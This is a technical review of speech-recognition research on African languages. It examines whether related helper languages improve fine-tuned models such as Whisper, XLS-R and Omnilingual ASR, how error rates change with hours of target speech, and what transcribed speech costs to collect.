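Developers who have little transcribed speech in one language often fine-tune a model on another, the helper language, before fine-tuning it on the target. Van der Westhuizen, Padhi and Niesler (2021) built the first recognisers for Bambara and Maasina Fulfulde in *Multilingual training set selection for ASR in under-resourced Malian languages*. They had so little data of their own that they also used six small datasets in other languages. If transfer works better between similar languages, a related helper should reduce errors more than an unrelated one.

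San and colleagues added helper speech without transcripts during continued pre-training. The experiments below add transcribed helper speech during fine-tuning, so the model also learns to transcribe the helper language.

### Six versions of one experiment

The most thorough test on African languages comes from Florian, Amol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Linguistic Relatedness on Cross-Lingual Transfer*. Their main target was Kalenjin, a Nilotic language of Kenya. The helpers were two other Nilotic languages, Luo and Maasai, and two unrelated ones, Kikuyu (Bantu) and Somali (Cushitic). The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Whisper-Small on 1, 10 and 70 hours of each helper. They then fine-tuned each of these 12 models, and the original Whisper-Small, separately on 1, 10 and 70 hours of Kalenjin, and tested all the resulting models on the same 15 hours of Kalenjin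 speech.

They repeated this with one change at a time:

- They replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone.
- They made Luo the target and Kalenjin a helper.
- They trained on two related helpers in turn, Luo and then Maasai.
- They switched to WAXAL, with Ganda as the target, Nyankole and Soga as related Bantu helpers, and Acholi and Oromo as unrelated ones. The maximum here was 25 hours per language.
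- They replaced Whisper-Small with Whisper-large-v3, XLS-R and the CTC version of Omnilingual ASR.

The experiments cover ten languages. To check that "related" languages were measurably similar, the team compared transcripts and found that languages in the same family shared more letter sequences. They did not compare the languages' sounds directly because the pitch and resonance measurements were too unstable.

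### What "equivalent" means here

An ordinary significance test cannot show that a helper makes no difference. A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. Florian and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that a large difference exists and asks whether the data rule it out. With $\delta$ as the WER after a related helper minus the WER of the models in the comparison group, they estimated a 90% confidence interval $[L, U]$ for $\delta$ by resampling the test recordings 5,000 times. They called two groups of models practically equivalent if

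$$-5 < L \quad \text{and} \quad U < 5$$

in percentage points of WER. If the whole interval lay beyond −5 or +5, they called the difference practically meaningful.

The test can show that an effect is smaller than five points, but not that it is zero. San and colleagues' best helpers lowered the WER by 1.5 points in Punjabi and 1.0 in Setswana compared with training on ten hours of the target language alone. The test would count gains of that size as equivalent to no gain, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Five points is also a looser standard at low error rates. It is 8% of Whisper-Small's WER on Kalenjin after 70 hours, but 18% of its WER on Luo.

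The intervals also account for the choice of test recordings but not for chance differences between training runs. For each amount of target speech, the team trained only one model without a helper. When Luo was the target, related helper languages seemed to lower the error by 3.4 points with one hour of Luo and raise it by 4.0 points with ten hours. No obvious property of the languages would explain that reversal, so differences of three or four points may well be noise.

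### Before any target speech

The table gives the change in WER, in percentage points, that came from using related helpers. Negative numbers favour them.

| Setting | No target speech: against unrelated helpers | No target speech: against no helper | One hour: against unrelated helpers | One hour: against no helper | Most target speech: against no helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Small, Kalenjin | −1.7 | −8.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | +1.2 |
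| The same with LoRA | +0.1 | −13.0 | +0.5 | +1.7 | −0.1 |
| Luo as target | −4.3 | −15.1 | +0.4 | −3.4 | +0.8 |
| Two related helpers in turn | −12.7 | −19.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 | +2.8 |
| Ganda as target | −35.6 | −16.1 | −2.1 | −1.7 | +2.5 |
| Whisper-large-v3, Kalenjin | −1.8 | −3.6 | −2.6 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| XLS-R, Kalenjin | +0.8 | +3.7 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| Omnilingual ASR, Kalenjin | +2.3 | +15.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 | +1.6 |

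Before any training on target-language speech, related helper languages lowered Whisper-Small's error by 8 to 19 points, but unrelated helpers usually did about as well. Related helpers were clearly better in only two settings. One compared training on two related helpers with training on a single unrelated one, so the second round of training could explain part of the lead. The other was Ganda, where most of the 35.6-point gap comes from the unrelated helper Acholi. Models trained on Acholi had an average WER of 160% on Ganda.

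All of these models were useless as recognisers, with average WERs between 92% and 160%. WERs that high are a poor measure of how close the output is to the right sounds. Dhasmana, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) also measured CER in *DonorRank*, and relatedness mattered much more. They fine-tuned w2v-BERT 2.0 on up to seven hours of one WAXAL language and tested it on the others without further training. On Ganda, the model trained on Nyankole had a CER of 21.7%, compared with 47.2% for the model trained on Oromo. Neither produced a usable transcript, with WERs of 82.4% and 100.2%, but the Nyankole model had clearly learned something that carried over to Ganda.

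Some of the advantage of training on a related language comes from a shared script. A model trained on Tigrinya got 38.7% of characters wrong in Amharic, while one trained on Oromo got 96.7% wrong. Tigrinya and Amharic are both Semitic, but they are also the only two WAXAL languages written in the Ethiopic script.

To predict the best helper without trying them all, Dhasmana and colleagues trained a ranking program on the results for some languages and used it to rank helpers for a new one. On 20 closely related Indian language varieties, it beat the simple rule of choosing the closest relative. On WAXAL it did no better than the rule overall and was worse at picking the top helper. When they gave the program one type of linguistic information at a time, location worked best on WAXAL and sound patterns worst. Wu and colleagues' correlations for Javanese and Sundanese also favoured location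 over sound patterns.

The paper concludes that relatedness alone is not enough to choose a helper, but its WAXAL evidence for this is partly the result of a labelling problem. The paper lists one language as Maasai, which is Nilotic, and reports that the supposedly unrelated Shona was a better helper for it than Acholi (a CER of 33.9% against 48.5%). Olufemi and colleagues, who used the same corpus, list no Maasai but do list Masaaba, a Bantu language of Uganda that is related to Shona and not to Acholi. The rule also chose Ewe as the closest relative of Soga, although Ganda was available, probably because the language database had the wrong entry. Relatedness is therefore likely to be a better guide than the paper's comparison implies.

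Other studies find weaker effects. *Dialect Matters* (2026) tested w2v-BERT 2.0 across Indian language varieties and found that WER rose with distance on the family tree, but the rank correlation was only 0.33. Florian and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Liebl, Chambers and colleagues fine-tuned XLS-R on languages similar to an unseen target in descent or in sound, and that this did not reliably improve transcription of the three targets tested. A test on three languages can easily miss an effect of that size.

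### After an hour of target speech

Training on one hour of Kalenjin speech cut Whisper-Small's WER from 122.0% to 81.1%, more than any single helper did. With one hour or more of target speech, every difference between related helpers, unrelated helpers and no helper was within the five-point bounds in all eight rows of the table. With the most target speech, models that had started with a related helper were slightly worse than models without one in seven of the eight settings. These differences are small, but there is no sign that the test missed a small benefit from related helpers.

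The Ganda results are the most informative because Ganda and Soga are very closely related. After one hour of Ganda, models that had trained on Soga first had an average WER of 68.2%, compared with 71.2% for those without a helper language and 71.9% for those that had trained on Acholi first. After ten hours, training on Soga first no longer gave an advantage, with a WER of 68.5% compared with 66.6% without a helper.

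These models may have been far less accurate than the data allow. With 25 hours of Ganda and no helper, Florian and colleagues' Whisper-Small had a WER of 58.3%. Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on roughly as much Ganda from the same corpus and got 24.9%. Olufemi's team removed faulty recordings and used different training settings and test splits, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the 33-point gap suggests that the training recipe matters far more than the choice of helper, and a model trained with a better recipe might also use a helper's speech differently.

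The experiment also did not test any amounts of target speech between zero and one hour. *Which Languages Transfer Best to Warlpiri* (2026) describes fine-tuning Whisper models, with the help of other languages, to transcribe Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia for which target speech was extremely scarce. The WER was 32.6% with Assamese, the helper that sounded most like Warlpiri by the study's measure. It was 37.6% to 40.7% with Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and 48% to 50% with Javanese and Japanese, which were among the least similar. None of these languages is related to Warlpiri, so similarity of sound made a difference here even without shared descent. The 17-point range is well outside Florian and colleagues' bounds. The study covers only one target language, but it suggests that the choice of helper can matter when there is hardly any target speech.

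### What the base model has already learned

Florian and colleagues' models without helpers also allow a rough comparison between relatedness and coverage. Of the four models, only Omnilingual ASR had Kalenjin in its training data. The table gives each model's WER (%) on Kalenjin by hours of Kalenjin fine-tuning.

| Model | Parameters | Trained on Kalenjin before | 0 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 70 hours |
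|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Small | 244 million | no | 122.0 | 81.1 | 75.9 | 63.0 |
| XLS-R | 300 million | no | 100.3 | 82.0 | 67.4 | 63.9 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.55 billion | no | 112.0 | 82.1 | 66.2 | 56.7 |
| Omnilingual ASR | 6.5 billion | yes | 87.3 | 71.8 | 62.4 | 58.5 |

Omnilingual ASR led XLS-R by 13 points with no Kalenjin fine-tuning, by 10 points after one hour and by 5 points after 70 hours. Its lead after one hour was larger than any effect of training on a related helper language first. This fits the claim that coverage matters more than relatedness, but model size and the amount of training data could also explain the lead, because Omnilingual ASR is more than 20 times the size of XLS-R and was trained on about ten times as much speech.

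After training on one hour of target speech, the large Whisper model was no more accurate than the small one, so size alone probably does not explain Omnilingual ASR's ten-point lead at that stage. After 70 hours, the large Whisper model was more accurate than Omnilingual ASR. Coverage therefore seems to help most when there is little target speech, and its advantage can disappear with more.

The effect of a helper language also depends on whether the model already covers the target language. Training Omnilingual ASR on Luo first raised its WER on Kalenjin from 87.3% to an average of 110.0%, and training it on Maasai first raised it to 95.5%. The model lost some of its ability in Kalenjin while training on a related language, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

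Olufemi and colleagues found the same thing in seven other languages. They fine-tuned the 1.6-billion-parameter Omnilingual model on 18 of the WAXAL languages and tested it on the one left out. They also gave the 7-billion-parameter version ten transcribed recordings of the language as examples, without fine-tuning it. The table gives the WER in percent.

| Language left out | Relatives among the other 18 | As released | After training on the other 18 | Larger model with ten examples | After training on the language itself |
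|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 5 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 36.0 | 29.7 |
| Ewe | 2 | 57.2 | 96.7 | 53.7 | 28.7 |
| Tigrinya | 1 | 74.3 | 92.0 | 64.0 | 37.7 |
| Fula | 0 | 58.4 | 87.1 | 51.2 | 38.6 |
| Acholi | 0 | 64.8 | 90.8 | 46.4 | 33.0 |
| Malagasy | 0 | 28.5 | 75.5 | 26.9 | 11.7 |
| Wolaytta | 0 | 81.3 | 87.2 | 72.4 | 35.8 |

Training on 18 other African languages made the model worse in every case, by 6 to 47 points. Including related languages did not consistently reduce the drop, since the model worsened more on Ewe than on Fula or Acholi. The ten examples helped, but the larger model still averaged 19 points worse than with fine-tuning on the target language itself.

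The team ran a second version with Whisper-Small and three languages it does not support, so the model had no earlier knowledge of them to lose. After training on the other 18 languages, the WER was 84.1% in Ganda, 102.0% in Ewe and 132.0% in Fula. Ganda has five Bantu relatives in the training set and Fula has none, which fits the similarity claim. Olufemi and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion from three languages.

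Models with no prior training gain the most from a helper language. Khare, Mittal and colleagues (2021), in *Low Resource ASR*, used 100 hours of English audiobooks as the helper for six languages, including Amharic. They compared a Transformer trained from scratch with wav2vec 2.0, already trained on untranscribed English speech. The table gives the WER, in percent, after ten hours of target speech.

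| Target | From scratch, no helper | From scratch, English first | wav2vec 2.0, no helper | wav2vec 2.0, English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 65.5 | 29.4 | 23.8 | 24.0 |
| Telugu | 87.1 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 37.6 |
| Gujarati | 55.2 | 33.4 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| Bengali | 93.4 | 57.1 | 29.4 | 32.3 |

Training on English first cut the error by 22 to 36 points for the model with no earlier training and made almost no difference for wav2vec 2.0. Florian and colleagues' four models had all trained on hundreds of thousands of hours, so they resemble the models in the last two columns.

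Khare and colleagues proposed rewriting the English transcripts in the target language's script so that the model would train on the right letters. This helped wav2vec 2.0 a little in Hindi, Telugu and Gujarati but not in Amharic. With ten hours of Amharic, the WER was 36.2% without a helper language and 39.5% with rewritten English. With one hour, the figures were 58.0% and 59.4%. The automatic conversion into Amharic script matched English sounds less well than the conversions for Hindi and Gujarati did, which may be part of the reason. The Amharic test set was also only 44 minutes long.

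Florian and colleagues cite this work as evidence that an unrelated helper can improve transfer. It can, but a direct comparison in the same paper favours a related one. With ten hours of Gujarati, the model trained from scratch had a WER of 35.4% after 40 hours of Hindi and 38.1% after 40 hours of English. With about 40 hours of Gujarati, the WERs were 18.3% and 21.3%. So for a model with no earlier training, the related helper lowered WER by about three points more than the unrelated one, even with far more than an hour of target speech.

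Kim, Jang and Kim (2025), in *Improving Cross-Lingual Phonetic Representation of Low-Resource Languages Through Language Similarity Analysis*, also trained a network from scratch, with 43 million parameters. It output phonetic symbols rather than ordinary spelling, which removes differences in script. The researchers compared four training sets: the target language alone, its whole family, all 22 languages in the study, and the target with the three languages whose sounds occur in the most similar proportions. They also fine-tuned XLSR-53 on the target alone. The table gives the percentage of sounds that each model got wrong for the four sub-Saharan languages.

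| Language | Hours | Target alone | Family | All 22 | Three most similar | XLSR-53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 0.03 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 46.4 | 50.2 | 98.7 |
| Tigre | 1.12 | 74.5 | 82.4 | 29.6 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| Amharic | 1.60 | 82.9 | 86.2 | 36.6 | 29.0 | 31.1 |
| Hausa | 3.95 | 40.8 | 82.9 | 41.9 | 36.4 | 35.7 |

In three of the four cases, choosing helper languages by sound worked better than training on all 22 languages, and it used far less data. It roughly matched XLSR-53 where there was more than an hour of target speech, although XLSR-53 was trained on 56,000 hours of speech. Wu and colleagues found that lists of sounds were poor predictors of transfer. Counting how often each sound occurs may explain the difference.

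The study's other conclusion, that training on a language's family can do harm, is doubtful. The family models had error rates of 82% to 86% on all the Afro-Asiatic targets, and about 80% on Hindi, even though the training data included Urdu, which is nearly the same spoken language. The model trained on all 22 languages was also trained on these recordings and did much better. Training probably failed for these two families, so the results cannot show that related languages were poor helpers.

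### How close the helper is

Florian and colleagues used Luo and Maasai as related helper languages for Kalenjin, but neither is very close to it. The three languages belong to different branches of Nilotic, and their speakers do not understand one another. Before Whisper-Small was trained on Kalenjin itself, training it on Luo left its average WER on Kalenjin almost unchanged, at 122.2% against 122.0% without a helper. Training it on Kikuyu, which is unrelated to Kalenjin, lowered the average to 110.1%.

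Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, used much more closely related helper languages. MMS has one shared network and a small set of extra layers, called an adapter, for each language it supports, but it has no adapter for Kalenjin or Maasai. The team fine-tuned the adapter for Sabaot, a variety of Kalenjin, on Kalenjin recordings, and the adapter for Samburu, which Maasai speakers can understand, on Maasai recordings. They compared these with new adapters trained from scratch on the same recordings, and kept the shared network fixed in both cases.

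The borrowed adapters reduced CER by 6% to 20% and WER by 3% to 9%, in relative terms. At a WER of 60%, for example, the WER reduction would be about two to five percentage points. Most of that range would count as equivalent under Florian and colleagues' rule, so the two results can both be true.

Unlike Florian and colleagues, Muchai and colleagues did not start any adapter from an unrelated language. An adapter already trained for Kikuyu might also have beaten a new one, which starts from random values. The team trained each model only once, and notes that the result might change with more target data. The gain is good evidence for starting from a near-dialect when one is available, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from the dialect being near.

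### When the helper enters training

In sequential fine-tuning, the model is trained on the helper language first and the target language last, so it can forget the helper while learning the target. Training on both together avoids this. Olufemi and colleagues trained one Omnilingual model for each language family and one for all 19 languages, each for 5,000 steps, and compared them with separate models for each language. The table gives the average WER in percent.

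| Family | Languages | Separate models | One model for the family | One model for all 19 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bantu | 6 | 30.3 | 31.1 | 30.1 |
| Kwa | 3 | 42.5 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| Gur | 2 | 29.4 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| Cushitic | 2 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| Semitic | 2 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 33.7 |

Adding related languages reduced the error by at most a few tenths of a point in any family. The family models beat the 19-language model by two to three points in Gur, Cushitic and Semitic, but this is not clear evidence that relatedness helps, because the 19-language model had spent far fewer steps on each language. When the team trained it four times longer, it matched the family models in Cushitic and Semitic and narrowed the gap in Gur. Adding 13 unrelated languages did not increase the error for Bantu.

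Olufemi and colleagues warn against treating these results as general statements about transfer. Omnilingual ASR had already been trained on all 19 languages, so it may already have gained what it could from related languages, and each language had at least 25 hours of transcribed speech. Muchai and colleagues, with 200 hours per language, found that separate models beat a joint one in 10 of 12 comparisons across six languages and two base models. In one large exception, joint training lowered Whisper's CER in Somali from 35% to 23%.

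San and colleagues added the helper language earlier, during continued pre-training, so the encoder could learn the sounds of both languages before being trained to transcribe either. Their gains were still small, although Hindi is much closer to Punjabi, and Sesotho to Setswana, than Luo is to Kalenjin.

A related helper language would have the best chance of making a practical difference when the model has no earlier training in the target language and gets only a few minutes of speech in it. None of these experiments compares a near-dialect with an unrelated helper under those conditions.

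## Experiments that vary the amount of target-language speech

One hour of Kalenjin speech improved Whisper more than any helper language did. AfriHuBERT's lead over the encoder it extends roughly halved as the amount of transcribed speech increased from ten minutes to three hours. Transcribed speech in the target language therefore seems to make up for weak pre-training. Researchers have measured how many hours are needed by fine-tuning the same models on increasing amounts of speech, and several recording projects have published what such hours cost.

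### From one hour to 400

Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, fine-tuned four models on 13 African languages, using 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 hours of speech per language, as far as the data allowed, plus 400 hours for Swahili. The test recordings for each language stayed the same. The table gives the average WER in percent for the languages with enough data at each size. It leaves out Kinyarwanda, which the team did not use to train all four models.

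| Hours | Languages | XLS-R | w2v-BERT 2.0 | Whisper-Small | MMS-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 77.3 | 43.3 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| 5 | 12 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| 20 | 12 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 26.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 25.4 | 23.8 | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| 100 | 7 | 30.4 | 30.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |

The average error rates rise at 100 hours only because Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu, which have the lowest error rates, have no more than 50 hours of speech and are therefore missing from that average. With one hour, the best and worst models were 34 points apart, and w2v-BERT 2.0 and MMS were each the most accurate in six languages. With 20 hours, the gap was 3.5 points, and each of the four models was the most accurate in at least two languages. Whisper, whose original training data had almost no transcribed African speech, was by then nearly as accurate as the others.

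The gap at one hour is probably overstated, because some of the training runs failed. XLS-R got every word wrong in Akan, Bemba, Ewe and Shona, and MMS did the same in Ewe and Shona, with nearly every character wrong as well. Different training settings might have avoided this.

Results also differed widely within individual languages, which the averages do not show. In Swahili, MMS was the most accurate model with one hour of speech (24.8% WER) and the least accurate with 400 hours (20.9%), while XLS-R's WER fell from 58.2% to 11.4%. In Ganda, Whisper had a WER of 20.5% with 200 hours, and the other three models had about 40% or more.

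The results give mixed evidence on the effect of pre-training coverage. Bemba is the only one of these languages missing from MMS's Bible recordings, yet MMS had the lowest error in Bemba at every size up to 20 hours. In Kinyarwanda, MMS had about 2,000 hours of pre-training speech. After 200 hours of fine-tuning, its WER was 19.4%, compared with 32.4% for Whisper-Small. But Nahabwe and colleagues left XLS-R and w2v-BERT 2.0 out of the Kinyarwanda test because those models had pre-trained on the same Common Voice recordings. They report that MMS had too, so its lead may come from that overlap.

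The type of speech mattered more than the choice of model. After 50 hours of read sentences, all four models had a WER between 2% and 13% in Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu. After 100 hours of conversational speech in Akan and Bemba, their WER was still between 28% and 42%. The languages differ too, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of speech type, but it agrees with the tests that used read and spontaneous recordings of the same language.

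### When an added language model helps

A CTC model has no text-generating decoder to favour likely words. Nahabwe and colleagues therefore built a separate language model for each of 12 languages, from collections of 1.7 million words (Bemba) to 62 million (Afrikaans). It estimates the probability of each word from the four before it. A search program then looks for the transcript $Y$ with the highest value of

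$$\log P(Y \mid X) + \lambda \log P_{\mathrm{LM}}(Y)$$

where the first term is the recogniser's score for the audio $X$, the second is the language model's score for the text, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the language model gets. The table compares the WER with and without this step, at the largest training size for each language.

| Language | Hours | XLS-R | XLS-R with language model | w2v-BERT 2.0 | w2v-BERT 2.0 with language model |
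|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 400 | 11.4 | 6.6 | 18.5 | 11.8 |
| Ganda | 200 | 40.5 | 17.4 | 39.8 | 16.3 |
| Shona | 100 | 25.8 | 30.2 | 22.6 | 9.3 |
| Bemba | 100 | 42.5 | 58.5 | 36.2 | 26.3 |
| Lingala | 100 | 18.8 | 25.4 | 24.2 | 22.7 |
| Bambara | 20 | 20.0 | 17.5 | 36.8 | 50.2 |

In Ganda, the language model cut the error by more than half and put both CTC models ahead of Whisper. Whisper's lead without the language model probably came from its decoder.

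Nahabwe and colleagues think the language model hurt accuracy where its text, such as news or scripture, did not match the style of the recordings. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in Shona, Bemba, Lingala and Bambara the same text helped one encoder and hurt the other. A poorly chosen $\lambda$ is another possible cause. The largest gains may be overstated, because Common Voice volunteers read written sentences aloud and the paper describes no check that the test sentences were absent from the text collections.

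### How quickly the gains shrink

In 2026 CLEAR Global, a non-profit language organisation, pooled results from several African projects and estimated that each doubling of the training speech cuts WER by 19.2%. That is a log-log slope of about −0.31, slightly steeper than the slope of −0.25 across languages for Whisper's original training hours. CLEAR Global presents the estimate only as an illustration, because it mixes a few languages, models and recording qualities.

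Within one language, the gains shrink faster than this estimate implies. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper-large-v3 on 1 to 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda. The WER was 47.6% with one hour, 12.5% with 50, 9.8% with 200 and 7.1% with all 1,400. Each doubling of the data cut the error by about 21% up to 50 hours, but by only about 11% after that.

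Akera and colleagues conclude that 50 hours of speech can be enough for practical use. Their recordings had single speakers and little background noise, and they note that the test set lacks the noise and variety of real use. Nahabwe and colleagues used a smaller model, Whisper-Small, and different recordings in their Kinyarwanda test, and the WER was still 49% after 50 hours.

The same team's Kikuyu model had an average WER of 30.3% after 270 hours. Among the 2,187 test recordings with a WER of 40% or more, a simple program labelled 39% as having noisy or unclear reference transcripts. That share is probably too high, because the program also applied the label to very short transcripts with many errors. Another 48% had no identified cause.

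CLEAR Global gives more direct evidence of poor Kikuyu data. Badr Abdullah of Saarland University trained w2v-BERT 2.0 on about 140 hours of Kikuyu and never got the WER below 25%, while 200 hours of Swahili gave 9.7%. Some of the Kikuyu recordings had no transcript, some transcripts contained unexplained tags, and letters such as ũ were encoded in two different ways. With 120 hours of noisy Fula speech, the best WER was 40%, from MMS. Adding more hours of this quality may improve accuracy only slightly.

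Accuracy can also appear to reach a limit because the test counts acceptable words as errors, which extra speech cannot fix. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025) showed native speakers the words that their models most often got "wrong". The speakers accepted all 19 Luo words and all 20 Hausa words, mostly as legitimate alternative spellings, but only 2 of the 20 Chichewa words.

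### Up to 450 hours in six languages

In the study that borrowed adapters for Kalenjin and Maasai, Muchai and colleagues also varied the amount of training speech in those two languages and in Kikuyu, Luo, Somali and Swahili. They fine-tuned Whisper-large-v3-turbo on up to 200 hours per language, and MMS-1B and Phi-4-multimodal, a Microsoft language model that accepts audio, on up to about 450 hours.

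Between 150 and 450 hours of speech, MMS's average CER fell by only 0.7 points. Phi-4's fell by 4.4 points: it improved in five languages but worsened by five points in Swahili. Only MMS's improvement was statistically significant, because Phi-4's results varied much more between languages. Muchai and colleagues suggest 150 to 200 hours as a first target for models that train only an adapter.

The 450 hours are the total speech the model processed, including repeats. The corpora have only 235 hours of Maasai, 280 of Swahili, 342 of Somali and 387 of Kalenjin, so part of the extra training in these four of the six languages reused old recordings. The result is weak evidence about the effect of adding new speech in those languages. It is better evidence for Kikuyu and Luo, which have over 500 hours each. MMS still gained only about one point in those two languages.

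DeRenzi and colleagues trained MMS adapters on Hausa and saw almost no improvement after 50 hours of speech, while w2v-BERT 2.0 was still improving slightly at 250 hours. The limit may be the adapter rather than the data, because extra speech can change only the adapter's few layers.

Training fewer parameters can help when there is very little data, because the model is less able to memorise the recordings, but it does not always help. *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) compares LoRA, which trains fewer parameters, with full fine-tuning on five minutes of children's speech. LoRA lowered the WER from 47.4% to 41.1% in Afrikaans but raised it from 80.4% to 88.7% in Xhosa.

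### Architecture, coverage and language family

Phi-4 had the lowest character error rate (CER) in four of the six languages when each language had its own model and 200 hours of training speech. Microsoft released Phi-4 with speech recognition for eight languages, while MMS supports 1,162. Muchai and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than pre-training coverage.

Their design cannot support this because, as they acknowledge, they tested only one model of each architecture. Phi-4 also contains a language model with 5.6 billion parameters, and the team trained its whole audio encoder but only the adapters in MMS. Phi-4's lead could come from its size, its knowledge of text or the amount of retraining.

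The ranking also changed with the training method. To vary the hours of training speech, the team trained one Phi-4 model on all six languages together. At 450 hours, that model had a lower CER than MMS in Kalenjin, Luo and Somali, but a higher CER in Swahili (26% against 25%), Maasai (48% against 36%) and Kikuyu (33% against 17%).

Whisper's results are even weaker evidence about architecture. Its CER in Kikuyu was 71% after fine-tuning on 200 hours of speech, and the team did nothing to stop its repetition loops. Akera and colleagues' Whisper model got only 30% of words wrong on other Kikuyu recordings, so the way the team fine-tuned Whisper probably explains much of its high error rate. Nahabwe and colleagues' averages support a narrower conclusion, that coverage matters much less after about 20 hours of transcribed speech.

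Muchai and colleagues also see a pattern by language family. Swahili and Kikuyu, both Niger-Congo, mostly had the lowest error rates, Somali was in between, and Kalenjin and Maasai had the highest. They link the high error rates to vowel harmony, tone and complex word structure. Luo does not fit this explanation well, because it is Nilotic like Kalenjin and Maasai and has both tone and tongue-root harmony, yet its error rates were low. The order also does not hold for every model. With 150 hours, MMS had a CER of 37% in Somali, 36% in Maasai and 31% in Kalenjin.

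The team warns that the pattern is a correlation across six languages and cannot show that language structure causes the errors. The Swahili recordings came from a different corpus, and Maasai had the least speech.

### New subjects and new kinds of recording

A model that works well on its own test set may fail on speech about another subject. Muchai and colleagues tested this in Kikuyu by adding 38 hours of speech about agriculture to 200 hours of general speech. They used two agricultural test sets, one from the same collection as the added speech and one from a different source.

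Adding the agricultural speech lowered MMS's CER from 33% to 21% on the first set but raised it from 32% to 56% on the second. The MMS adapter seems to have learned the peculiarities of one collection rather than how people talk about farming. The other two models gained more, with Phi-4's CER falling by up to 83% on the first set and Whisper's by up to 70% on the second. The team did not test 38 extra hours of general speech for comparison, but its other results suggest they would have changed the CER by less than a percentage point.

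DONDO, a set of recognisers that Azunre and colleagues built from w2v-BERT 2.0, shows how low error rates can be when training and test speech are alike. It covers 27 language varieties, including many with little other transcribed speech, such as Gonja, Kusaal and Nzema in Ghana. Most of the training speech is readings of religious texts, and the test speech is of the same kind. The table compares the WER of DONDO's single-language models with that of the best type of model that Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned on WAXAL's picture descriptions.

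| Language | DONDO, religious readings | Fine-tuned Omnilingual, picture descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shona | 3.0 | 21.3 |
| Dagaare | 3.7 | 28.9 |
| Ewe | 4.5 | 29.1 |

The models differ, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from the recordings. Azunre and colleagues expect worse results on spontaneous speech and offer the models as a starting point for further fine-tuning. Their description of the data does not give the hours of speech per language, so DONDO cannot show how much speech was needed to reach the low error rates.

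DONDO also includes five regional models, each covering several languages. Joint training helped most where the single-language model was poor. It cut the WER from 30.1% to 13.4% in Fante and from 26.5% to 16.9% in Meru. Both had a close relative in the same model, Asante Twi for Fante and Kikuyu for Meru. But Kikuyu's own WER rose from 8.1% to 15.2%.

### The cost of 150 hours per language

DeRenzi and colleagues estimate that an hour of transcribed speech costs at least US$100 to 150 in the best case. They calculate a cost of about $345 per hour of Hausa from the reported total cost of NaijaVoices. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports a Gates Foundation grant of $2.2 million for 9,000 hours of African Next Voices in 18 languages, or $244 per hour. The true figure is higher because Meta also contributed, according to Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare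 (2025), who work on the project.

| Basis | Cost per hour (US$) | 150 hours in one language | 150 hours in each of 100 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeRenzi and colleagues' best case | 100–150 | 15,000–22,500 | 1.5–2.3 million |
| African Next Voices, Gates grant only | 244 | 36,700 | 3.7 million |
| NaijaVoices, Hausa | 345 | 51,800 | 5.2 million |

At the same rates, covering 2,000 languages would cost between $30 million and $104 million. Smaller languages would probably cost more per hour, since the projects in the table recorded mostly large languages with many literate speakers.

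Transcription takes most of the work. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, had ten native speakers of Bambara correct machine transcripts of 53 hours of speech. Each hour of speech took 30 hours to correct in the laboratory and 36 in the field. At that pace, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to transcribe 150 hours of speech. Most small languages also have no machine transcripts to start from.

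*AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a Kenyan project, paid speakers $16 per approved hour of recording, transcribers $38 per hour and reviewers $27 per hour of review, not including travel, meals and venues. The transcribers' rate is probably for an hour of recorded speech, because if it were for an hour of work, transcription alone would cost over $1,100 per recorded hour at Diarra and colleagues' pace.

Not all recorded speech is usable, which adds to the cost. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) describes 612 hours of Bambara recordings that were cut into segments to make a 423-hour corpus. At that ratio, a project would need to record about 217 hours to get 150 usable hours. Using a speech recogniser to draft the transcripts shortened the work, so the first hours in a new language are likely to be the slowest to transcribe.

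DeRenzi and colleagues supplemented real Hausa recordings with synthetic speech, using a language model to write sentences and a speech synthesiser to read them aloud. The synthetic speech cost less than 1% as much as real recordings, not counting set-up. w2v-BERT 2.0 fine-tuned on 250 real and 250 synthetic hours had a WER of 26.2% on FLEURS and 22.9% on NaijaVoices, compared with 26.9% and 22.5% when fine-tuned on 500 real hours. The saving is smaller than these results suggest, because going from 250 to 500 real hours also brought only a slight improvement.

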